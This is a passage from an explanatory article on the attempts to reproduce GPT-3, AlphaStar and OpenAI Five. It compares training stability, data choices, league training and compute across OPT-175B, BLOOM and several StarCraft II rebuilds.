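Other changes helped less. The engineers replaced AdamW, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, with a simpler rule, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Resetting the protective factor ended some divergences but not all. Moving to a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models, made the run faster and reduced the growth of numbers in the last layer.

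Yang thinks these changes were probably one reason OPT-175B "failed". The likely reason is that a model learns less from each batch when the learning rate is lower. If Meta lowered the rate too early, OPT-175B would have learned less from its 300 billion tokens than GPT-3 did from the same number. But OPT-175B started from a higher rate than GPT-3, and any normal schedule lowers the rate eventually, so the cuts may have done little harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test each change separately without greatly increasing the cost. They know that the run continued after the changes, but not which were necessary or whether any made the final model worse.

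### How Google dealt with loss spikes

Yang contrasts OPT-175B with Google's PaLM, which needed almost no changes during training. When the loss spiked, Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier, skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, and kept the learning rate on its planned schedule. Each batch held at most 4 million tokens, so one skip discarded up to 2 billion of the 780 billion tokens Google had collected.

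Yang credits the success of this method partly to Google's preparation. Google had fixed the order of the training text in advance, and the run could be repeated exactly from any checkpoint. It had also designed the network to be more stable, for example by adding a penalty that kept certain internal values close to zero. PaLM also used bfloat16, the default on Google's own chips. Meta adopted few of these measures, and some of Google's settings would probably not have suited NVIDIA's processors.

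Skipping text does not always work. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* describes a later open model with 32 billion parameters, whose error spiked during training and then settled at a worse level than before. Its developers skipped the step that had caused the spike, but this did not fix the problem. They skipped far less text than Google did, so this is only weak evidence against Google's method.

PaLM's good results also do not prove that a smoother training run would have improved OPT-175B. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on more than twice as much text as GPT-3, which took about eight times as much compute. It would probably have beaten both GPT-3 and OPT-175B even after a difficult run.

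### Filtering and duplicates

Yang's other main explanation is that the copies were trained on worse text. The filtered web pages in GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that contains a lot of spam and broken text. OpenAI trained a small program, called a classifier, to score each page by how closely it resembled collections that OpenAI considered good, and used the scores to select pages. It then trained GPT-3 on the better collections more often than their size alone would justify.

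This kind of filter could matter a great deal, because a model trained on 300 billion tokens of mixed quality learns partly to predict junk. Yang reports that neither Meta nor BigScience applied such a classifier, and that other research had found that a smaller amount of good text can produce a better model than a larger amount of mixed text. But nobody trained OPT-175B on text filtered OpenAI's way, so the filter's effect on this model is unknown. Some of Meta's sources had also already been through selection, including OpenWebText2, a public imitation of the web collection OpenAI made for GPT-2.

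An appendix to the GPT-3 paper describes both the classifier and the removal of duplicates, so Yang is only partly right that OpenAI never revealed the details of how it prepared the training data. But outsiders did not have the filtered text itself.

Duplicates can harm a model because it spends training time on repeated text and may memorise passages instead of learning general patterns. Both OpenAI and Meta searched for them with MinHash, which reduces each document to a short numerical fingerprint so that a program can quickly find overlapping documents. OpenAI removed documents that overlapped heavily with others, which shrank its datasets by 10% on average. Meta removed a document only if its estimated similarity to another was at least 95%, so a page copied with a new header and a few changed paragraphs could stay in the dataset.

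Zhang and colleagues found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised others to clean it further. Yang takes this to mean that many duplicates remained in OPT-175B's training text. However, Zhang and colleagues may have been describing the Pile before they cleaned it. Elsewhere they mention only the duplication that arises when datasets overlap. Yang also notes newer research in which duplicates did less harm than researchers had thought.

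Meta collected about 180 billion tokens of text and trained OPT-175B on 300 billion, so it used the average document about 1.7 times. OpenAI had 500 billion tokens to choose from for GPT-3, and although it repeated its best sources, it drew on a much wider range of text overall.

Meta's collection was small partly because of the stability problems. In trials with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, some parts of the Pile made the gradients spike, so Meta left these out, along with others it considered unsuitable. The parts it dropped included the Pile's two main sources of computer code. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how leaving out the text that caused spikes affected the model's performance.

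Meta also added a large amount of Reddit discussion, keeping only the longest chain of replies in each thread. This probably explains why OPT-175B was better than davinci at recognising hate speech and more likely to produce toxic text, differences that have little to do with general ability. Zhang and colleagues attribute both to the model's exposure to unmoderated conversation.

### BLOOM's languages

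BigScience built BLOOM to be multilingual, which partly explains its weaker English. Its training dataset, ROOTS, contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English makes up about 30% of it, followed by Chinese at 16%, French at 13%, and Spanish and computer code at about 11% each.

If English made up the same share of BLOOM's training tokens as of its bytes, BLOOM was trained on about 110 billion tokens of English. GPT-3 was trained on about 280 billion. A model can transfer some knowledge between languages, but BLOOM had much less opportunity to learn English idiom or facts that appear only in English sources. This is the most obvious explanation for its lower scores in English. Training on many languages also made BLOOM much more useful outside English. Le Scao and colleagues found that it summarised text in a range of languages better than OPT-175B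 did.

BLOOM's vocabulary probably did not add to the problem. Multilingual models sometimes split English words into more tokens than an English model would, which leaves less room for text in each prompt. To avoid this, BigScience gave BLOOM a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. On a standard sample, it averaged 1.15 tokens per English word, the same as OpenAI's vocabulary.

Yang suspects the kind of text more than the mix of languages, and argues that ROOTS contains too many academic datasets and too little general web text. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 38% of ROOTS, compared with 60% of GPT-3's training text. BigScience chose many of its sources by hand, with help from fluent speakers of each language. It avoided a filter like OpenAI's because such filters can build in the preferences of the people whose text serves as the standard of quality. Le Scao and colleagues cite research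 finding that choosing pages by their popularity on Reddit led to a US-centred view of the world. BigScience meant its own filter to remove only text that people had not written for other people, such as spam and the output of faulty programs.

Neither BLOOM nor OPT-175B consistently beat the other. On seven English tasks from SuperGLUE, BLOOM generally scored lower than OPT-175B when the prompt contained no worked example. With one example, it scored higher on four tasks and matched OPT-175B on the others. These leads mean little because the average score across prompts was close to chance on most of the tasks.

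BLOOM's weakness was clearer in programming. It solved 15.5% of the problems in the HumanEval test on its first attempt, almost the same as the 15.4% for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. Both models were trained on similar proportions of code, but BLOOM had almost nine times as many parameters. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, BLOOM solved 55% and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 41%.

### BLOOM's extra normalisation step

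BigScience ran into instability before it began training BLOOM. Some of its trial runs, which trained models with 104 billion parameters on V100 processors using float16, diverged beyond recovery. In other cases the error spiked and took about 2,000 steps to return to its earlier level. The engineers changed several settings, including the limit on gradients that Meta later lowered, but this did not help.

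One change, called embedding normalisation, did make BigScience's trial runs much more stable. The first layer of a language model, the embedding, turns each token into a long list of numbers. BigScience added a step immediately after it that rescales each list to a standard average and spread, so that no token can send unusually large numbers into the rest of the network.

In experiments on models with 1.3 billion parameters, BigScience found that the extra step also made them worse at tasks given without worked examples. It kept the step anyway, because it preferred a slightly weaker model to a failed run on a supercomputer that it could use only for a limited time. The engineers could not easily reverse the decision later, because the step has its own weights and must be in the network from the start of training.

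BigScience then got access to A100 processors, which support bfloat16, and used that format for the final run. The run had a single spike, from which the model soon recovered. Le Scao and colleagues credit bfloat16 with solving the instability, and concede that it might have made the normalisation step unnecessary. Yang makes the same point and counts the step among the likely causes of BLOOM's weakness.

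This is the best-supported of the proposed causes, since BigScience measured the harm directly. But the experiments compared models less than a hundredth of BLOOM's size. Le Scao and colleagues question whether results from small models apply to BLOOM, citing research in which networks began to behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters. The final run also combined new processors, a new number format and the normalisation step, so it is unclear which of these made it stable.

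BigScience also stopped training BLOOM before the learning rate reached its planned minimum, but this probably did little damage. The rate was meant to fall gradually to a tenth of its peak over 410 billion tokens, and it had fallen to about an eighth when training stopped at 366 billion. The last 25 billion tokens were repeated text, which BigScience added in response to DeepMind's Chinchilla results.

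### The experiments that nobody ran

To find out which of these causes mattered, a laboratory would have to retrain the same model with one thing changed, such as OPT-175B with GPT-3's learning rate or BLOOM without the normalisation step. No one did this at full size. Yang estimates that a single run of OPT-175B's size needed about 1,000 A100 processors for at least two months, and suggests that the public could probably have reproduced GPT-3 eventually if it could have afforded many attempts.

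## AlphaStar and its partial reproductions

AlphaStar has been partly reproduced, though people often say it never was. Several teams have trained strong agents with DeepMind's method. One of these agents beat two professional players in June 2020, eight months after DeepMind published its full results, and anyone can download some of the others. But each team trained its agent for only one of StarCraft II's three races, and no known open agent plays all three at AlphaStar's level. Unlike the copies of GPT-3, which were built to do everything GPT-3 did and fell slightly short, these agents were built to do a third or less of what AlphaStar did, though the best of them may do that part just as well.

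### How AlphaStar learned from human games

Each player in a StarCraft II match chooses one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Each race has its own buildings and units and needs different tactics against each of the three. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race. Each network had 139 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and 84 million of those were used only in training. AlphaStar was expensive because it had to play so many games, not because its networks were large.

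At each step, the network receives a list of up to 512 units, a coarse map and statistics such as the agent's stock of resources. A memory component stores what the agent saw earlier, since enemy units disappear from view when no friendly unit is near them. The network then chooses what to do, how long to wait before looking again, which units should act and what they should target, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. A separate program limits the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds.

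DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate humans by predicting their next action in 971,000 games from players in the top 22%. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. This raised the network's win rate against "Elite", the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss. The imitation agent ranked above 84% of human players on Blizzard's servers before any reinforcement learning.

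Imitation also gave the agent a range of strategies that it would probably not have found by trial and error. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose when it first tries aircraft, because it uses them badly, so training pushes it back towards ground units. It would have to get thousands of actions right in a row to discover a good air strategy by chance.

To preserve these strategies, DeepMind used a summary of a human player's strategy, called z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. During imitation, the network received the z of the game it was copying. DeepMind left z blank 10% of the time so that the agent also learned to play without it. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind often gave the agent a z from a random human game and rewarded it for following that strategy.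 Part of this reward was larger when fewer changes were needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. AlphaStar played its rated matches with z blank, so it chose its own strategy.

The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A single result after thousands of actions gives little information about which of them helped, so a second part of the network estimated the likely result from the current position. Training favoured actions after which the game went better than estimated. During training, this estimator also received information about the opponent's hidden units, which made it more accurate. DeepMind added a rule that concentrated learning on good stretches of play. The program used what actually happened for as long as the agent's later choices looked at least as good as average, and replaced everything from the first poor choice onward with the estimate.

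Finally, training penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation agent. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human data mattered in a smaller experiment that used one map and only the Protoss race. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the easiest built-in bot scores 418.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
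| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning alone did not reach the level of the easiest bot. Adding it to imitation learning helped little until DeepMind used the human data to guide the reinforcement learning.

### Why self-play goes in circles

In StarCraft, as in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. DeepMind uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why ordinary self-play fails. Suppose version 1 of an agent always plays rock. Version 2 trains against it and learns to play paper, version 3 learns scissors, and version 4 learns rock again. Each new version always beats the previous one, but version 4 is no better than version 1.

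An older method, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if one past version plays rock and another plays paper, the agent's best choice is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors would beat paper but lose to rock. The agent switches to scissors only once paper has become common among its past versions. In the long run the three choices become about equally common, and no opponent can exploit that mix. In StarCraft, though, this method wastes many games on old versions that the agent almost always beats.

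AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours difficult opponents. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the program gives that opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p and picks opponents in proportion to their weights. A larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. If p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. Since an agent learns little from losing constantly, DeepMind used a different weight, x(1 − x), for agents that were struggling. This favours evenly matched opponents, and the same three would get 18%, 50% and 32% of the games.

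These opponents came from a league, to which every agent regularly added a frozen copy of itself. DeepMind trained 12 agents at once:

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation agent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players by difficulty (50%), past main exploiters and players it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents only | Each time it adds a copy to the league |
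| League exploiter | 6 | All past players, by difficulty | A quarter of the times it adds a copy |

Only the main agents had to play well against everyone, so an exploiter could specialise in a single trick as long as it worked. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, it left a copy in the league and started again. The weighting rule then kept matching the main agents against that copy until they could beat it.

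In the smaller Protoss experiment, ordinary self-play produced a rating of 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 for DeepMind's mixture of self-play and prioritised opponents. But the self-play agent was much more prone to forgetting how to beat its past versions. Its win rate against the hardest of them averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it further to 1,824. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

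### The result and what DeepMind released

AlphaStar's training league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips, 384 in total, and the league played 192,000 games at a time. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put all three in Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, on a European server with roughly 90,000 ranked players.

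Each final agent played only 30 rated games. Under DeepMind's rating formula, 30 games leave a standard error of at least 130 points, so the ranking of the three races is uncertain. The agents played on just four maps, under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

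In 2017, Blizzard and DeepMind released a version of StarCraft II for AI research. With the AlphaStar paper, DeepMind published pseudocode for all three parts of the training, a file with the network's details and settings, and recordings of AlphaStar's online games. It did not release the trained weights or the code that ran the league, so outsiders could not test their copies against the original. They had to test them against people, built-in bots or their own reconstructions of AlphaStar.

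DeepMind released more with *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded games. It includes a dataset, standard tools and several example agents, the best of which won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. The accompanying software contains network designs and scripts for offline training, but DeepMind notes that it has "not provided any online RL training code", so outsiders still had to write the league training code themselves.

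### SCC: Terran against professionals

The Beijing company inspir.ai built the earliest strong rebuild, StarCraft Commander (SCC). *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent, which the team began before they knew all of AlphaStar's details. They took their main ideas from a January 2019 DeepMind blog post about a preliminary version of AlphaStar. That version had beaten two professionals 5–0 each, but it played only Protoss on one map and did not have to move a camera to see different areas. SCC also saw the whole map at once, and its reinforcement learning used only Terran-against-Terran games on one map.

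The team kept imitation learning, z and the league, but redesigned the network and used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so SCC is a fairly loose replication. The paper doesn't state how many processors were used, but it reports that each agent ran about 1,000 games at once, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000, and gained about 30 years of playing experience, compared with 200. The longest training run for a main agent lasted 58 days.

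SCC also needed far less human data. Wang and colleagues trained one imitation agent on 4,638 games and another on 105,034, with otherwise identical settings, and both peaked at a win rate of just over 70% against the Elite bot. The larger set helped only when each training step used more examples. The imitation agent's win rate reached 97% with that change and further training on winning games by strong players.

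During development, SCC won five-game matches against four people, including two Grandmasters whom it beat 3–2 and 5–0. On 21 June 2020 it beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 in best-of-three matches. It also won nearly every game against built-in bots on unfamiliar maps and against bots playing the other two races, but no one tested it against people under those conditions.

The professional matches are impressive, but they include only four games, and SCC had no limit on how fast it could act. Late in training it averaged about 400 actions a minute, while AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259, depending on the race. Wang and colleagues consider SCC's rate comparable to that of top players, but it was well above the averages of 234 to 317 for AlphaStar's human opponents, so quick control may explain some of its success. The paper came without code or weights, so others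 had to rely on its reported results.

### TStarBot-X: why a faithful copy failed

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that the Chinese company Tencent trained to play Zerg against Zerg on one map. Training took 57 days on 144 NVIDIA V100 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores. The network had 20 million weights, about a seventh as many as AlphaStar's. Tencent published both the code and the trained weights.

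The team first tried to copy AlphaStar's league as closely as its resources allowed, with one main agent and four exploiters. This league generated new games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and processed them for training at 1/30 of its speed. The main agent improved, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, either a rush of small melee units called Zerglings or a push with tougher units called Roaches. The whole league used very few kinds of unit.

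The main problem was that Tencent's exploiters could not keep up with the main agent. AlphaStar's exploiters regularly reset to the imitation agent's weights and relearned how to threaten the main agent within a day or two. At Tencent's speed, the same number of training steps would have taken more than ten days, and the training league would have gained very few new opponents. When the team shortened the cycle, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. They also restarted from a weaker imitation agent. AlphaStar's had reached Diamond, the third-highest of the game's seven leagues, while Tencent's sometimes lost to players in Platinum, one league lower.

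Han and colleagues made three changes to the league:

- **More varied exploiters.** They trained six versions of the imitation agent on human games that featured a particular unit or tactic, and started some exploiters from these. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, so that it did not have to start from the beginning.
- **Hand-written rules.** In a few critical situations, an extra penalty pushed the main agent towards an expert's choice. One rule told it to build a Spire or a Hydralisk Den, which give access to units that can fight aircraft, after it saw an enemy air unit.
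- **A more recent reference point.** For the last 15 days, the main agent also paid a penalty for moving too far from its own version of about 12 hours earlier. AlphaStar's penalty referred only to the imitation agent, and Tencent's imitation agent was too weak to be a good guide.

The team compared these changes in week-long tests on the full hardware. The varied exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, the rules helped slightly, and the recent reference point helped a great deal. Earlier, when imitation training gave all recorded actions equal weight, the imitation agent won 68% of its games against the Elite bot. Giving less weight to very common actions, such as waiting, and more to rare ones raised this to 85%.

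The finished agent beat two players in Master, the second-highest league, by 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters by 7–0 and 4–1. Both Masters normally played other races, so the Grandmaster results are more informative. One Grandmaster specialised in Zerg. The other, a top-50 player who used both Zerg and Protoss, won one game and found the agent poor at multitasking. Like SCC, the agent had the advantage of not having to move a camera. In DeepMind's tests, an imitation agent beat the Elite bot 96% of the time without a camera and 87% with one.

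Han and colleagues conclude that a faithful copy of AlphaStar "can not succeed" with so much less computing power. Their evidence supports this for their own set-up, which differed from AlphaStar's in other ways too. Their network was smaller, and their league had only one race, so its agents met fewer strategies. Zerg against Zerg may be an especially narrow match-up, since Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar, too, relied on just four types of unit in these games. DeepMind's method may therefore have worked as described, but only with enough games and varied enough opponents.

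SCC's developers had run into the same difficulty. As their league grew stronger, training a useful exploiter from the imitation agent took longer and longer. They therefore started some exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a particular z, such as an early raid with fast infantry. This required no hand-written rules. Both teams had to change the league to make it work on a smaller budget.

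### mini-AlphaStar and DI-star

*mini AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reduced the scale much further. It includes all of AlphaStar's main components but makes the settings adjustable, so that a single server can run the training. The code and trained models are public. The imitation agent learned from 50 expert games on a small map, and the best version after reinforcement learning beat the game's easiest built-in bot 85% of the time.

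That bot is a very weak opponent. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists ten levels of built-in bot, from "Very Easy" at level 1 to "Elite" at level 7, followed by three that cheat. SCC won at least 96% of its games against level 10. mini-AlphaStar is useful for studying how the parts fit together, but it did not reproduce AlphaStar's performance.

DI-star is the strongest candidate for an open replication of part of AlphaStar. Its developers, at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, released a trained agent and later the code for imitation and reinforcement learning, under a licence that allows commercial use. According to the project's description, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the imitation agent plays at Diamond level and the final agent at "master or grandmaster". People can download several versions with different styles and play against them on a home computer,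 but all of them play only Zerg against Zerg.

In June 2022, SenseTime (2022) made the stronger claim that DI-star had "reached parity with top professional players in multiple games" after five weeks of training and 100 million games, compared with about 26 million games for Tencent's agent. But SenseTime gave no scores and did not say how much hardware it had used. The head of technical research, who praised the agent's level, was well qualified to judge it as an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion, but also worked for the company. Master or Grandmaster level is therefore the safer estimate.

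DI-star has not become a full replication since then. The project's description still lists stronger agents as work in progress, and Good First Issue's *DI star* dates the latest code change to March 2025. The developers kept the agent on an old version of StarCraft II because later changes to the game had a large effect on the agent's performance.

### ROA-Star: a longer test against professionals

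Tencent returned to the problem with ROA-Star, which plays Protoss against Protoss on one map. Huang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They trained four agents for 50 days, using 64 V100 GPUs and 4,600 CPU cores for each. They limited ROA-Star to about one action every 130 milliseconds, and it averaged fewer than 240 actions a minute.

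Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's league for comparison, and again saw its exploiters lose their ability to find weaknesses as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues had reported a similar decline in their main exploiters' success in the original paper, but took it as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues think the exploiters had become too weak to find the flaws that remained. Both could be true, but people later found a weakness in AlphaStar, which suggests that its exploiters had missed something.

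ROA-Star gives most of its exploiters a specific z to follow. Some start from the current main agent and refine a strategy that already works well for it. Others start from the imitation agent and practise a strategy that the main agent carries out badly, and so has probably explored too little. A separate network predicts what the opponent is building out of sight, and the agent earns a reward when its scouting improves that prediction.

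Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days on equal hardware, then tested both against every player from the two leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. DeepMind's original had trained for longer and on more hardware, so it may not have had such a serious weakness.

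ROA-Star's test against humans was the most demanding that any of these agents faced. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played it 20 times over two sessions a week apart. They could study recordings between games, and two chose to be paid more for each win. ROA-Star won more often at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned how it played, and it finished with 32 wins and 28 losses. It then won one best-of-three match and lost another against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player.

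Huang and colleagues call the agent "superhuman", but these results put it about level with strong professionals. They also claim to have used orders of magnitude less computing power than AlphaStar. ROA-Star's main agent trained on about 4.4 × 10^10 game steps, roughly a quarter as many as each of AlphaStar's main agents. The reduction is nearly 13-fold only if whole leagues are compared, and AlphaStar's league was training three races.

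| System | Races | Training hardware | Best result against people | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | All three | 384 TPUs, 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players | No |
| SCC (2020) | Terran v Terran | Not stated, 58 days | 2–0 against each of two professionals | No |
| TStarBot-X (2020) | Zerg v Zerg | 144 V100s, 57 days | 7–0 and 4–1 against Grandmasters | Yes |
| mini-AlphaStar (2021) | Not stated | One server | None reported | Yes |
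| DI-star (2022) | Zerg v Zerg | Not stated, 5 weeks | Parity with professionals claimed, without scores | Yes |
| ROA-Star (2023) | Protoss v Protoss | 256 V100s, 50 days | 32–28 against three professionals | None announced in the paper |

The results in the table do not rank the agents reliably. None of the rebuilders could enter their agents on Blizzard's official servers as DeepMind had, so none has a rating to compare with AlphaStar's. Matching AlphaStar would also take much more than training one of these agents three times, once for each race. AlphaStar's main agents learned to play against all three races on several maps, while each of the strong rebuilds did its reinforcement learning with a single race on both sides.

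### Weaknesses in AlphaStar itself

Others used the game recordings DeepMind published to study how AlphaStar lost. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) examined 90 of its games. In one, a Protoss opponent used a "cannon rush", secretly building defensive cannons next to AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar had learned a response, but the opponent protected a cannon by placing it between other buildings. AlphaStar lost after its workers split up to attack several targets and failed to destroy the cannon in time. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness and attributed it to poor scouting.

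In another game, a Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which are invisible unless the enemy has a detector. AlphaStar could have built a detector but never did, and its army advanced and retreated under the Lurkers' fire for minutes. A person can work out from the rules that an invisible enemy calls for a detector. Liu argues that AlphaStar could not reason this way and was limited to what it had seen in human games or discovered in training.

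Liu also found that AlphaStar's strategies were repetitive. In 93% of its Zerg games, it built a second base and then produced the same unit, the Ravager. It also tended to repeat plans that had failed. Liu blames the lack of a planning component like the one DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used to look ahead through possible moves. DeepMind deliberately left this out because looking ahead requires an accurate model of what will happen next, which is hard to build for a game with so much hidden information.

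Some of the agent's strength may have come from mechanical advantages that its limits did not remove. It could select its own units anywhere on the map, and never clicked on the wrong one. In its Protoss games, according to Liu, it made 124 useful actions a minute, excluding camera movements, while its opponents made 78. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the professional player who approved the limits and co-wrote the paper, thought that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a person could achieve. AlphaStar still earned its Grandmaster rating against people who were free to try any strategy, but these criticisms suggest that it would have done worse in a long series against the same opponents, the test that ROA-Star later took.

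### StarCraft work in 2025 and 2026

Newer research has not produced an open agent that matches AlphaStar. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone for StarCraft II. Many researchers now use the game to test language models, which receive a text description of the game and reply with orders. Such a system could in principle match AlphaStar without copying its method, but the published results are far below its level.

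In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), an agent built on the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo won 57.5% of its games against the level 5 bot and 15% against level 6. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the effects of its orders before it gives them. These predictions raised the larger version's win rate against the level 7 bot, called Elite, by 30 percentage points. SCC's imitation agent had already beaten that bot in 97% of games.

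Current models have had only limited tests. *JEV-Star* (2026) combines a fast controller with planning by OpenAI's GPT-6. Its ten recorded wins come from small battle scenarios, not full games. On one of the six maps, the controller won twice alone and only once with GPT-6's help.

In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each language model an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people. McPheeters acknowledges that the time limit held the models back, and a model with weeks and a large computing budget might train an agent as DeepMind did.

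## OpenAI Five and the missing open copy

Nobody is known to have released an agent that plays Dota 2 as well as OpenAI Five, or one that matches it even in part of the game, as some StarCraft rebuilds matched AlphaStar. OpenAI itself came closest to a replication in 2019, when it trained a second agent from scratch in two months with about a fifth of the compute. The new agent beat the old one almost every time. A year after OpenAI's win, Tencent had a similar agent for a different game. The result was therefore repeatable, at least by OpenAI, so the lack of an open copy needs another explanation.

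### How the agent played

Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Heroes earn gold by killing enemies and spend it on items that make them stronger. OpenAI Five takes about 20,000 steps in a game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

At each step, the agent received about 16,000 values instead of images of the screen. These values described what a human player could find out, such as the position and health of every visible unit. It then chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 typical of people. It also received all its information at once, whereas a person has to click on different parts of the map. Berner and colleagues do not think these differences gave it much of an advantage.

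Five copies of one network with 159 million weights controlled the five heroes. Each copy received almost the same input, plus a signal that identified the hero it controlled. Most of the weights were in a recurrent layer, a memory like AlphaStar's that passes information from each step to the next.

### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI trained the network with an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). As in AlphaStar's training, the network estimates how well it will do, and the algorithm makes an action more likely if the game then goes better than estimated.

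PPO limits how much one batch of games can change the network. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises the smaller of r × A and r′ × A, where r′ is r held between 0.8 and 1.2. If the agent chose an action with a probability of 10% and it turned out better than expected, raising that probability above 12% on the same data doesn't increase the quantity PPO maximises any further.

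Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five started from random weights and did not imitate human games, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the system in 2018. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Each past version had a score, q, and the program picked it with probability proportional to e^q. The score fell when the current agent beat that version and stayed the same when the agent lost, so the program picked difficult opponents more often. OpenAI Five had no exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league.

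Besides winning, OpenAI rewarded intermediate results that human players consider good, which gave the agent more frequent feedback. These are called shaped rewards. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying one of the outermost towers 2.25, and each unit of gold 0.006, while dying cost a point. The program made three adjustments:

- It subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one team's gain was the other's loss.
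- It shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play, because heroes earn far more late in a game and training would otherwise have neglected the opening.
- It mixed each hero's own reward, ρ, with the team's average, ρ̄, to give (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄. OpenAI raised τ, which it called "team spirit", from 0.3 to 1 during training, so that heroes first learned to fight and later to cooperate.

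Shaped rewards may have been less essential than they seem. In a small test that rewarded only winning, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, though it needed much more training. The test was too short to show whether such an agent could reach professional level.

OpenAI (2019) had expected to need new ideas, such as hierarchical learning, in which an agent plans at several levels of detail, but most of the research effort went into reaching the necessary scale instead. Each update used one to three million steps of play. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs calculated the updates, while other GPUs chose the actions and more than 100,000 CPUs ran the games.

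OpenAI could not save computation by reusing old games. At first it sent data for training only when a game had finished, by which time the network had been updated thousands of times and the data was often useless or harmful. It later sent data after every 34 seconds of play. In smaller experiments, a delay of a few minutes slowed learning significantly, and using the same data two or three times halved the speed of learning.

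### The limit of 17 heroes

Sources differ on how hard it would have been to expand OpenAI Five's pool of 17 heroes. Before the match with OG, OpenAI trained with up to 25 for several weeks. The agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the added heroes, but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. Berner and colleagues later found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but they measured only early training and warn that the slowdown might grow. Tencent's experiments, described below, suggest that it does.

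### Surgery

The game and OpenAI's own code kept changing during training. Restarting after every change would have been too expensive, so OpenAI developed "surgery", a set of methods for moving a trained agent into a changed network or game without losing its skill.

The simplest kind of change added new information to the input. OpenAI set the weights for this information to zero, so the network at first behaved exactly as before, and training then adjusted the weights if the information was useful. Zero weights did not work when OpenAI doubled the size of the recurrent layer, because the new units would all have stayed identical, so it gave them small random weights, as large as it could without noticeably weakening the agent. OpenAI introduced new actions in a gradually increasing share of training games, starting from none, which gave the agent time to learn them without spoiling the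 rest of its strategy.

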